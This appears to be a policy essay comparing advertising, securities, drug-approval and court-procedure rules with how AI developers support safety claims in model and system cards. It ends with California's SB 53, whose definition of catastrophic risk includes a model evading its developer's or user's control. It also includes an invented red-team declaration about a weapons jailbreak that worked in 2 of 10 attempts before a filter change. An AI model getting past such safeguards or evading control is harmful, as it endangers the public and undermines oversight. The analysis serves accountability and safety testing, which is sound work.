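Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that it said could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a text was written by a person or an AI. It marketed the tool to advertisers, students and other writers, and claimed to have trained it on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built and trained the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on abstracts of research papers and published it online with their test results.

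Workado took its figure from the students' results on academic text. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, which was much closer to what Workado's customers submitted. The model's best overall accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC accused Workado of misusing one measure of performance, but it confused two others when it announced the case. It gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. But 53.2% was the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, not its accuracy across all texts. If half the test set was human writing and both figures came from the same test, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, while a coin toss would get about half of them right. Workado's claim was still far from the truth for most of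 its customers.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". Workado must have this evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the tests objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in light of all the other relevant evidence, so Workado cannot cite a favorable study and ignore unfavorable ones.

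Workado must keep its test protocols and test data, its reasons for choosing its metrics, its explanation of why the test data suit the product's expected uses, and records of how it kept test material out of the training data. For five years after it last makes a claim, it must also keep any evidence that contradicts the claim, including customers' complaints. Readers of model and system cards would benefit from a similar requirement to keep contradictory evidence, since they seldom learn whether unfavourable results exist.

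The FTC proposed the order in April 2025 and approved the final version on 28 August, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado paid no money but had to email its customers about the settlement, and each future violation could cost it up to $53,088. One such penalty would be negligible for a leading AI developer. Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no court ruled on how much evidence an accuracy claim needs. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) concluded that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing.

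Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit vacated a false-advertising order that the FTC had issued after an internal proceeding.

### Challenges by competitors

A competitor has the expertise to recognise a bad test and a commercial reason to complain about it. It can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that covers false advertising, but it must prove that the claim is false or misleading. The FTC can act if the advertiser merely lacks evidence. Nikolaidis (2026), in *Literally False or Merely Misleading*, points out that a Lanham Act verdict settles only whether the party with the burden of proof met it with the evidence it presented. An advertiser can therefore win without showing that its claim is true.

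The National Advertising Division (NAD), which the advertising industry founded in 1971, offers a cheaper way to challenge a claim and expects the advertiser to support the claim. BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs NAD, accepts challenges from companies, consumers and advocacy groups, and promises decisions on simple cases within 20 business days. Participation is voluntary, but if an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow NAD's recommendations, NAD refers it to the FTC.

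Competitors brought 106 of the 143 matters that NAD closed in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). Consumers brought none, and NAD opened 34 itself, including its reviews of AI features in phones, office software and baby monitors. In one AI case, the advertiser claimed a productivity gain, but its study showed only that users felt more productive.

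In September 2026, the National Advertising Division (NAD) ruled on Sonova's challenge to advertising by Starkey, a rival hearing-aid maker. Starkey had claimed that its Omega AI device gave "up to a 6.5 dB advantage" in making speech intelligible. It had tested hearing aids on a dummy head in noisy settings and counted how many words Whisper, an AI transcription program, could recognise. Kelley Drye's *NAD Addresses Whether Advertisers Can Use AI To Substantiate Claims* (2026) reports that NAD accepted AI testing in principle but found no evidence that Whisper's results matched what human wearers hear. Four of the five rival brands had also updated their main hearing-aid models since the test. AI developers have the first problem when they use AI judges to grade answers, and the second when they keep advertising a lead over competitors' older models.

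NAD can also examine evidence closely in cases it opens on its own initiative, such as one against SafelyYou, which sells an AI system for detecting falls in care homes. The company submitted data on more than 143,000 falls. Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* reports that NAD still rejected the claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls", because SafelyYou had acknowledged in its own report that the data did not establish causation. NAD accepted a narrower claim about reductions in the communities that used the system. It also accepted the claim of over 99% accuracy but, according to Mondaq's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers*, recommended disclosing that the figure came from a single study.

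AI developers would probably challenge a rival's capability claims more readily than its safety claims. A developer could win customers by showing that a rival's benchmark lead is false. It would be less inclined to attack a rival for writing that it believes its safeguards are sufficient when its own card contains a similar sentence.

### Whether a card is an advertisement

These rules may not apply to cards. The National Advertising Division (NAD) defines national advertising as a paid commercial message that the advertiser controls and uses to sell a product or persuade people of its value. The definition includes claims on a company's website. A card is usually on the developer's website and names a product, but developers also write cards for researchers and regulators, and much of the content would discourage buyers.

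Courts deciding whether speech is commercial consider whether it looks like an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected a false-advertising claim based on a scientific article's conclusions on a question scientists still disputed. A developer could argue that its card is more like that article than an advertisement.

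The argument is weaker once a developer puts a result on a launch page, which is much easier to classify as advertising than a system card. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra's "0% of cases" result on the decoy test on its launch page, but put its caution about the result in the system card. NAD expects companies to disclose important limits on AI claims clearly and close to the claim, so a caution in a separate document might not satisfy it.

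Advertising law also protects people mainly as buyers. The FTC treats a misleading claim as deceptive only if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision. Someone choosing a coding assistant may not care whether it could help another person make a weapon, so a misleading claim about that risk might not count as deceptive.

### Materiality, half-truths and vague praise

In securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect on the company. A 2% chance that a developer will have to withdraw its main product could therefore be material. Harm to outsiders counts only as far as it would affect the company, for example through lost sales or lawsuits.

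A company has no general duty to tell investors every material fact. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the part of the main anti-fraud rule covering misleading statements prohibits half-truths but not silence alone. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but misleads because of what it omits. For example, a developer would mislead investors this way if it said that its model had failed every weapons test but omitted that the model had refused to answer most of the questions.

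In August 2026, a federal judge in New York let part of an investor lawsuit against the health company CVS proceed. The investors allege that CVS attributed its results to "strong underlying performance" when it had also used AI to deny claims improperly, according to their law firm (BFA, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the allegation was true.

Courts disregard "puffery", which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Investors sued Tesla over statements about the timing, safety and capability of its self-driving technology. The Daily Journal reports that the court dismissed the case because many of the statements were puffery, protected predictions or adequately qualified. In contrast, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a Delaware ruling that a company may be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by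 falsely presenting its AI as a working product.

According to a Law360 guide for defence lawyers, the puffery defence fails when a company combines vague praise with hard figures. A developer is therefore safer writing "industry-leading safety" without a refusal rate beside it, and so has a reason to publish fewer of the figures readers need.

Lawsuits over exaggerated claims about AI, or "AI washing", have become common. The consulting firm CRA (2026) counted 87 securities class actions over allegedly misleading statements about AI between 2021 and the first quarter of 2026. *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026) discusses fraud claims against Opendoor and Upstart, whose models allegedly could not adapt to changing conditions. Like the Workado case, these disputes concerned how a model performed outside the conditions that suited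 it.

Many such cases fail early, partly because fraud complaints have to meet strict pleading rules. Alston & Bird (2025) examined nine rulings on motions to dismiss, and in each one the court had dismissed at least part of the case. A dismissal does not mean the company's claims were accurate.

### Opinions and the facts behind them

Developers often express safety claims as beliefs, and the leading case on such statements is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued.

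The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still create liability if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false supporting fact. The Court also held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker omits material facts about how it formed the opinion or what it knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement.

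The Court gave the example of a company stating, "We believe our conduct is lawful." That statement could mislead investors if the company had not consulted a lawyer, as they would expect, or if the company knew that the government took the opposite view. But the company need not disclose every contrary fact. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, leaving out the doubts would not necessarily be misleading. Investors who sue also have to identify the particular facts the company omitted.

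Under this standard, a company can still lawfully omit some unfavorable facts when it gives an opinion. In a later case, *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a federal appeals court found no violation where a drug company had expressed optimism about regulatory approval but had not disclosed that regulators repeatedly voiced concern about the design of its trials. The court reasoned partly that sophisticated investors would expect regulators to raise objections during a review.

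Anthropic stated that "none of the participants" in its staff survey believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold for automating AI research. A reader would probably assume that Anthropic had treated all the answers alike, but it had asked only the employees with alarming answers to reconsider. If Anthropic had made this statement to investors, and it was important to them, the follow-up would be the kind of fact that *Omnicare* concerns. That alone would not establish fraud, which requires intent or recklessness.

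### Officers' certifications and private companies

Since 2002, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer have had to certify its annual and quarterly reports. Each states that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement or misleading omission. Each also states that they have evaluated the company's procedures for gathering the information and told the auditors about any fraud involving managers. An officer who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

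The executive who approved a release could sign a similar certification for the card, stating that they have read the unredacted results, know of no undisclosed result that contradicts the conclusion, and have given staff a way to object. Executives can know whether these statements are true, but they cannot honestly certify that nobody will misuse a model.

Securities law fits cards badly in other ways. Many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, grew large as private companies, which generally do not have to file certified public reports. The anti-fraud rule still applies when they sell shares privately, but people who buy no shares can't sue under it. For a public company as large as Google, a mistake about one model may be too small to affect the share price.

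### Approval before sale

Since 1938, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required evidence that a new drug is safe before it goes on sale, and since 1962 it has also required evidence that the drug is effective. To show effectiveness, a company needs "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which are trials with stated objectives and methods of analysis, a valid comparison group and reliable measurements. The trials must also limit bias, usually by assigning patients at random and often by concealing who received the drug. The FDA traditionally wanted two such trials, but since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with confirmatory evidence.

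A drug company pays for its own trials and usually runs them, so it has the same conflict of interest as an AI developer. The FDA counters this by reviewing the trial plan before human testing begins, obtaining data on individual patients, checking the analysis and inspecting trial sites. The company bears the burden of proof, since it cannot sell the drug if the evidence is insufficient.

A drug's approval covers only the uses on its label, which specifies the condition, the patients and the dose. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but a company that promotes an unapproved use risks prosecution. A comparable label for an AI model might state that the developer tested it as a chatbot with filters on, but not as an agent with laboratory tools.

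The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues met several of the FDA's requirements, including a control group and random assignment. But too few participants succeeded for the results to be clear, and they appeared after newer models had replaced the ones tested.

Speed is the clearest obstacle to reviewing AI models the way drugs are reviewed. The FDA aims to review a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it, after years of trials. Anthropic published cards for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in June, September and November 2026. Another obstacle is that drugs mainly harm the people who take them, whereas a model's worst harms may come from strangers whose behaviour no trial can reproduce.

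Drug law lets the maker of a generic rely on the approved original's trials if it shows that its version has the same active ingredient and delivers it to the bloodstream at a similar rate and in a similar amount. Anthropic argued similarly when it placed Claude Opus 5 below the CB-2 weapons threshold by comparing it with Mythos 5. However, the original drug has passed full trials, while Anthropic had said its judgment on Mythos 5 was much less clear than its judgments on earlier models.

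### "We believe the model is safe to deploy"

Suppose a developer writes this sentence on the day it releases a model, and its only evidence is one automated test in which the model gave no harmful answers. The conclusions below are the author's, not a court's or an agency's.

| Regime | Effect of "we believe" | What the developer would need | Result with only the one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Little, if readers would take the sentence as a factual assurance | Reliable tests that fit the product and its uses, completed before release | Probably unsupported |
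| Securities | Considerable: an honest mistake is not enough for liability | A sincere belief, and disclosure of any facts that conflict with its apparent basis | Probably misleading if investors would expect a broader review |
| Drugs | None: the agency's judgment decides | Approval for a defined use, based on trials and safety tests | No approval, and no right to promote the product as safe |

The developer might defend "safe" in an advertisement as puffery. The National Advertising Division (NAD) recently rejected that defence for "World's Highest Quality", a much vaguer phrase. Mondaq's *The Ad Standard* (2026) explains that the phrase became a factual claim because it appeared beside descriptions of specific product features. "Safe to deploy" beside a table of test results would be even easier to treat as factual.

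Most of the FTC's six factors would then call for strong evidence, because the claim concerns safety, buyers can't check it, and an error could be catastrophic. The cost of evidence could support either a stricter or a looser standard, since automated tests are cheap compared with training a model, while a laboratory trial is slow and expensive. The last factor is the hardest to apply because experts have not agreed on how much testing is reasonable.

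Securities law would require no particular test, but the developer would have to consider what "we believe" implies about its review. Investors would probably expect qualified staff to have taken enough time to examine the main risks. If the head of safety had advised against release, or a government institute had reported a serious failure, the developer could mislead investors by leaving that out. It could avoid this by disclosing the disagreement, even if its evidence was still weak.

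Under drug law, the sentence would be too broad to evaluate. The regulator would want to know who would use the model, for what, and with which safeguards. The developer could not promote the model as safe until the regulator approved it, because FDA rules bar companies from promoting an experimental drug as safe.

### Proposals to extend these regimes

Advertising law needs the least change, and its chief enforcer wants little of it changed. In September 2024, Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, called comprehensive new AI rules "foolish" at this stage. Kim reports that he wanted the agency to enforce existing law the same way whether or not AI was involved. That approach would cover false statements on a sales page but leave the legal status of model and system cards unsettled.

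In December 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their business. These disclosures would help investors compare companies, but the recommendation does not set a standard of evidence for a model's safety.

Some more ambitious proposals are modeled on drug law. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could require some algorithms to pass safety and effectiveness trials before sale. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA's history, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that copying drug approval unchanged would suit leading AI models badly, because regulators would struggle to define the product, estimate poorly understood harms and assign responsibility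 among the many companies involved. They expected better testing methods and experience with lighter regulation to reduce some of these problems.

The FDA's rules for medical devices partly address the problem of speed. A manufacturer of AI-enabled software can submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, the tests it will run on each one and the results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could publish a similar plan with its card, committing to repeat specified tests whenever it trains the model further, changes its filters or adds new tools. Any change outside the plan would require a new safety assessment before release.

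## What pleading rules and one-sided court proceedings require

Courts often have to act on claims that nobody has tested yet. A complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit, gives only the plaintiff's account, and in some proceedings a judge has to decide after hearing from only one side. American law has detailed rules for both situations. The applications to cards below are the author's inferences.

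### Facts that favour one explanation

Under Rule 8 of the federal pleading rules, a plaintiff needs to give only "a short and plain statement of the claim" (University of Iowa, *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*). For fifty years, courts were supposed to dismiss a complaint only if the plaintiff clearly could not prove any set of facts that would entitle him to win. The Supreme Court then made the test stricter in two cases.

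In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), consumers alleged that regional telephone companies had secretly agreed to stay out of one another's territory. Their main evidence was that the companies had stayed out. The Court held that this was not enough, because it was just as consistent with lawful behaviour. Each company might have decided on its own that expansion would be unprofitable.

*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) applied the test to all federal civil cases and divided it into two steps. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, alleged that the attorney general and the director of the FBI had approved harsh detention because of the detainees' race, religion and national origin. A judge first sets aside bare conclusions, such as the allegation that the officials knew of the discrimination and agreed to it, and then asks whether the remaining facts make the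 claim plausible. LawShelf's *Pleadings and Motions* quotes the requirement as "sufficient factual matter, accepted as true". Five of the nine justices thought Iqbal's facts had a more likely, lawful explanation.

A reader can apply both steps to a safety claim. Suppose a developer states in a model card that its model is "robust against misuse" and that testers found no harmful answers to 500 prompts. "Robust against misuse" is a conclusion, so the reader sets it aside. The test result is a fact, but a weak test could explain it as well as a safe model could. The developer needs to add a fact that favours the explanation that the model is safe, for example that an earlier model gave harmful answers to the same prompts.

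Fraud claims have to be more specific. Rule 9(b) requires a plaintiff to "state with particularity the circumstances constituting fraud or mistake". Alexi, a legal research company, quotes a 2012 ruling by a federal court in California that lists the necessary details: the time, place and specific content of the false statement, and the identities of the parties. One purpose is to give the accused something definite to answer. A developer that writes "our red team tested the model extensively" gives its critics none of these details and nothing definite to dispute.

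### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11, a lawyer must sign every complaint, or the party must if it has no lawyer. The signer certifies, usually not under oath, that the factual claims "have evidentiary support" to the best of the signer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The signer may include a claim that lacks support so far, but must identify it as such and expect to find support through further investigation. Lawyers usually mark these claims "on information and belief".

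Justia's *Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers* reprints the rule-drafting committee's notes on these duties. A 1983 amendment replaced a test of good faith with a stricter test of reasonableness. Courts are to judge an inquiry by what was reasonable to believe at the time, considering how long the signer had to investigate and whether he had to rely on his client for the facts. The 1993 notes add that marking a claim as still needing evidence does not excuse a failure to investigate. If no evidence is found, the signer must stop pressing the claim.

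A developer that says it "expects" a new filter to stop an attack has properly marked the claim as conjecture. Under a rule like this one, it would also have to revisit the claim later and withdraw it if tests did not support it.

*Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991) shows that a signature gives little assurance if the signer hasn't checked the claims. Business Guides published trade directories and planted small errors in them to catch copiers. It asked a court for an emergency order against a competitor, accusing it of copying ten planted errors, and its president signed one of the papers. Before the hearing, the company withdrew three of the ten accusations. The judge's law clerk then spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no error. The Supreme Court upheld a penalty against the company, holding that a party who signs must make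 a reasonable inquiry even if it has a lawyer.

The signature let the court penalise Business Guides, but the clerk found the mistake by making telephone calls. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing means. An executive could sign a model or system card with as little thought.

Penalties can also discourage people from correcting mistakes. According to the 1993 notes, lawyers sometimes kept doubtful claims because they feared that withdrawing them would be seen as an admission of wrongdoing. The rule now gives them 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged claim before the other side may ask the court for a penalty. Developers need similar protection, because they will correct their cards less often if critics treat every correction as proof of misconduct.

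### How courts guard against error when one side is absent

A court sometimes has to act before the other side can respond, for instance to stop someone from destroying disputed property. Rule 65(b), in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, allows an order without notice only if sworn, specific facts "clearly show" immediate and irreparable harm. The applicant's lawyer must also describe in writing any efforts to notify the other side, or explain why notice should not be required. A concurring judge in OpenJurist's *Arvida Corporation v. Sugarman* (1958) wrote that these conditions exist to give people "a chance to be heard" before a court restrains them.

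The order expires within 14 days unless the court extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. The court must hold a hearing as soon as possible, and the other side may ask to end the order on two days' notice. Private applicants must put up money to cover the harm if the order proves wrong.

In an ordinary lawsuit, a lawyer can usually leave unfavourable facts for the other side to find. In a one-sided proceeding, nobody else will mention them, so the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d), which most states have adopted in some form, requires the lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts he knows, "whether or not the facts are adverse". But the duty covers only what the lawyer knows. Under the same rule, a developer could comply by never running a test whose result it feared, so developers writing model cards also need a duty to investigate, like the one in Rule 11.

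Police usually apply for search warrants without the suspect present, and *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) covers cases where they mislead the judge. A detective had sworn in an affidavit that two of Jerome Franks's co-workers described his usual clothes, which matched a rape victim's account. The state courts refused to let Franks call both men to dispute this. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is entitled to a hearing if he makes a substantial preliminary showing that the affidavit contained a deliberate or reckless falsehood that was necessary to justify the search. An honest or careless mistake is not enough. If the defendant proves his claim at the hearing, the judge disregards the false statement and excludes the evidence from the search if the rest of the affidavit would not have justified a warrant.

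A defendant who never answers a lawsuit ordinarily admits its allegations by failing to deny them. Rule 55(d), in the University of Iowa's *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)*, makes an exception for the federal government, against which a plaintiff wins by default only with "evidence that satisfies the court". A federal statute gives foreign governments the same protection. A trial judge wrote in the Federal Supplement that neither standard is "easily defined".

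That opinion came from a lawsuit against North Korea by relatives of Dong Shik Kim, a missionary who disappeared in China in 2000. North Korea did not appear, and the trial judge refused to rule for the family because it had too little direct evidence that the state had tortured and killed Kim. The appeals court reversed this in a 2014 opinion, available on FindLaw. It accepted a South Korean court's finding that a North Korean agent had taken part in the abduction, along with expert testimony about how the regime treats such prisoners. Requiring first-hand evidence would have let a state escape liability by hiding what it did.

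The public does not take part when a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so its silence should not count as agreement. The developer therefore needs enough evidence to satisfy a careful judge, even if no critic has replied. The amount of evidence required should also depend on who could have obtained it, as in the North Korean case. A court can reasonably accept indirect proof from a family that has no access to a prison, but a developer controls the model, the logs and the testers' time, so it has much less excuse for gaps.

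### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether American agencies may monitor suspected spies and terrorists. The target is absent and usually never learns of the application. Since 2015, the court has had to appoint an outside adviser, called an amicus, when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless the court finds that appointing one would be inappropriate. The amicus can argue for privacy and explain technical matters, but does not represent the target.

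Sworn statements to the court can still be wrong or incomplete. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported at least 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. For example, the FBI did not tell the court that another agency had approved Page as a contact who reported to it about Russians he had met. Judges approved all four applications, but the department later conceded that at least the last two had lacked sufficient grounds.

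The officials who applied had sworn to their facts, and FBI rules required them to keep a file supporting each fact. The inspector general found the omissions because he could read the FBI's records. An amicus who argued only about the law would probably have missed those omissions. A developer that appoints a challenger should therefore let that person read test logs and question staff, as well as criticise the draft card.

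### Candour and floods of paper

A patent applicant also argues its case without an opponent, and the government examiner relies partly on what the applicant reveals about earlier inventions. Federal rules therefore impose a duty of candour on inventors, their lawyers and others closely involved in the application, who must disclose any information they know to be material to whether the invention qualifies for a patent. If a court later finds that they deliberately deceived the examiner about something important, it can refuse to enforce the entire patent.

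This penalty was so severe that applicants began to disclose almost everything. In *Therasense v. Becton Dickinson* (2011), a federal appeals court complained that applicants were burying examiners in documents of little value. Defendants in patent lawsuits were also routinely alleging dishonesty. The court narrowed the offence, so a defendant now generally has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the applicant meant to deceive and that the examiner would have refused the patent if he had known the truth.

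The facts of *Therasense* show why the duty is still worth having. Abbott, a maker of blood-sugar tests, told the American patent office that an earlier patent required a membrane over the sensor. It had given European officials a different account of the same wording but did not tell the American examiner about it. A search of earlier inventions might not have revealed the contradiction. A developer could similarly describe the same test result reassuringly in a card and more cautiously to a government institute.

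Cards could easily become overloaded in the same way. They are already long, and a developer that feared punishment for every omission could add thousands of pages of transcripts. Few readers would find the pages that contained the important result.

The *Therasense* standard would be too narrow for safety claims, because a developer could omit a serious failure by arguing that it would have released the model anyway. Developers should instead disclose any fact that would make a careful reader noticeably less confident in the claim. They should put the few most important facts beside the claim and the rest in an appendix. The employee who most doubts the conclusion should choose which facts go beside the claim.

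### Rules for a card

| Rule | Legal source | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Give particulars | Rules 8 and 9(b) | States who tested which version, when, how and with what result |
| Name a signer | Rule 11 | Has someone who knows the facts sign for them after a reasonable inquiry |
| Mark conjecture | Rule 11 | Labels what it has not yet shown, and drops it if support does not arrive by a stated date |
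| Disclose adverse results | Model Rule 3.3(d) and patent law | Puts the most damaging known facts beside the claim |
| Give up the benefit of a reckless claim | *Franks* | Strikes out the claim and decides again whether the remaining evidence justifies release |

A card will usually need several signers. Under Rule 56, people who give sworn statements to help decide a case without a trial must have personal knowledge of the facts. The head of a red team can meet that standard for the team's tests, while the chief executive can usually vouch only for the decision to release the model.

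Marked conjecture should count only as background, like the claims in Vishwarupe and colleagues' restricted tier.

The *Franks* rule suits cards better than the patent penalty because it removes only the false statement. A developer that lost its whole card over one reckless sentence would have strong reason to publish less. The rule's test, whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion, also works for statements that were not reckless. METR in effect applied it to Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 when it gave the survey little weight and accepted the conclusion on other evidence. Some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

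### A red-team claim as a sworn filing

Cards often include sentences like "Red-teamers found no serious vulnerability." The invented declaration below replaces that sentence with what a signer might have to tell a judge when the opposing party is absent.

> I, Dana Reyes, led the red team for Model Y, and I declare the following under penalty of perjury. I planned the exercise and read all eleven testers' reports and 140 of the 1,860 transcripts. The testers, eight of whom work for the company, attacked the launch checkpoint, with its outside filters on, from 4 to 15 May. On 1 May we defined a serious vulnerability as a method that obtains usable instructions for a listed weapon in at least 3 of 10 attempts. No tester found a method that met this definition. One tester found a method that worked in 2 of 10 attempts, which she considers serious and I do not. We changed a filter on 13 May,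 and the same method then failed in all 10 attempts. Nobody had time to attack the model with images, and we refused an outside team's request for a copy without filters. On information and belief, the new filter also stops variations on this method, but we have not tested any. I will publish results by 30 June or withdraw this claim. Nobody outside the company has examined these statements, because we finished testing three days before release.

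The original sentence was true under the company's definition, but paragraph 5 makes it hard to defend. A method that works in 2 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 3% to 56%, so the company cannot tell whether it falls below its own limit of 30%. The ten failures after the filter changed are still consistent with a rate of up to 26%. According to paragraphs 2 and 6, most of the testing took place before that change, so those tests give limited evidence about the version customers received.

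A fair summary would still fit on a launch page: "Our testers found one method that may be serious. We changed a filter, and the method has since failed ten times."

The words "under penalty of perjury" would probably have little legal force in a card a developer publishes voluntarily. Federal law lets such a declaration replace an oath where the law calls for a sworn statement, and a card on a company's website may not count as one. A named signer and specific facts would still help readers.

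### Where the analogy breaks down

The pleading rules help a developer write its claim clearly, but they set far too low a standard for releasing a model. A judge who applies *Iqbal* assumes that the factual allegations are true, whereas the reader of a card needs to find out whether its claims are true. Rule 8 also lets a party plead inconsistent claims. Under the 1993 notes, a signer certifies only that some evidence supports an allegation, not that the party will win. Courts can accept this low standard because a complaint only starts the case, and the other side can use discovery and trial to expose false allegations.

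A card often comes at the end of the process. If the developer releases the model on the same day, nothing like discovery or a trial follows, and the public is exposed to the risk immediately. The developer is asking for something closer to a judgment than to permission to sue, so it should have to meet the stricter rules for one-sided proceedings.

Even those rules depend on safeguards that model cards lack. An emergency order lasts days, while a model may stay on sale for months, and nobody can recall it once the public has downloaded its weights. Search warrants are an imperfect precedent for current practice, although they too have effects that no court can undo and require only probable cause, a fairly low standard. A search usually affects a few people and needs a neutral judge's approval, whereas a developer approves its own release, and its mistake could affect millions.

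Developers also have less excuse for hearing only one side. Police can't warn a suspect before a search without risking the evidence, but a developer could publish its threshold and much of its test plan months before launch and invite criticism, while keeping dangerous details confidential. Rule 65(b) suggests asking developers to explain in the card why nobody else had a chance to respond. A developer could answer that it finished testing three days before release, but that is a weak reason because it chose the release date.

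Developers could also borrow the expiry date. They might state in a card that its safety conclusion lapses after 60 days unless an outside evaluator has confirmed it, and that stricter safeguards apply if it lapses. They would have to give the evaluator access and enough time for a real test.

### When outsiders sue

Pleading rules can also protect a developer whose card is false. An outsider who sues must state enough facts in the complaint to survive a motion to dismiss, but the most important facts are in the developer's logs, which the outsider normally can't get through discovery unless the complaint survives.

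Suppose a customer sues over the invented claim that red-teamers found no serious vulnerability. She can easily satisfy part of Rule 9(b), because the card contains the date, the speaker and the exact words. She also has to explain why the statement was false and why the company knew it. If she writes only that "the company knew of serious vulnerabilities", the judge will disregard that as a conclusion. She needs something like the tester's report of a method that worked in 2 of 10 attempts, but she has never seen that report.

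She could show that researchers broke the model a week after launch. That would make the claim look weak, but it would be as consistent with an honest failure to find the flaw as with a lie. This is the *Twombly* problem again, and this time the ambiguity benefits the developer.

Rule 9(b) lets a plaintiff allege knowledge and intent "generally", but the Supreme Court held in *Iqbal* that "generally" does not permit a bare conclusion. Spencer (2020), in *Proposed Amendment to Rule 9(b)*, asked the committee that oversees the federal rules to add words that would let plaintiffs allege a state of mind without setting out the supporting facts. None of the civil-rule amendments listed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025* (2025) changes Rule 9(b).

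Investors face a still higher barrier. Since 1995, a federal statute has required them to plead facts that create a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness, and it usually halts discovery while the judge considers a motion to dismiss. Such rules have a legitimate purpose, because without them a plaintiff with no real case could use the cost of discovery to force a settlement, or a competitor could sue mainly to read a developer's confidential test results.

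Many courts relax Rule 9(b) when only the defendant has the facts. They let the plaintiff plead on information and belief if she explains the grounds for that belief. Those grounds could come from a former employee, a contradiction between two versions of a model card, or an outside evaluator's report. For example, METR's reviews of Anthropic described how the company had handled its staff survey, information that no outsider could have learned from the original report. Government agencies have less difficulty because many can demand documents before they sue.

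A developer that followed the rules for cards would give potential plaintiffs much of what they need. A plaintiff could quote the tester's disagreement in paragraph 5 in a complaint. Including that disagreement would also make fraud harder to prove, because the developer would have disclosed the fact it might otherwise be accused of hiding. But a vague card gives a plaintiff even less to use, and a cautious lawyer may well advise the developer to publish one. Voluntary rules are therefore unlikely to produce many declarations like Reyes's unless developers also face consequences for vagueness.

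## Enforcing truthful cards under current law

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can owe California up to $1 million under the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the law on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

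SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. SB 53 therefore covers a claim that a model cannot help build a novel weapon, but generally not a coding score or an assurance that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers.

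### What SB 53 requires a developer to publish

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these summaries cover the results, any involvement of outside evaluators, and the steps taken under the company's "frontier AI framework". The framework is a separate public document that describes how the developer sets thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities and decides on safeguards. Large developers must write one, follow it and review it every year.

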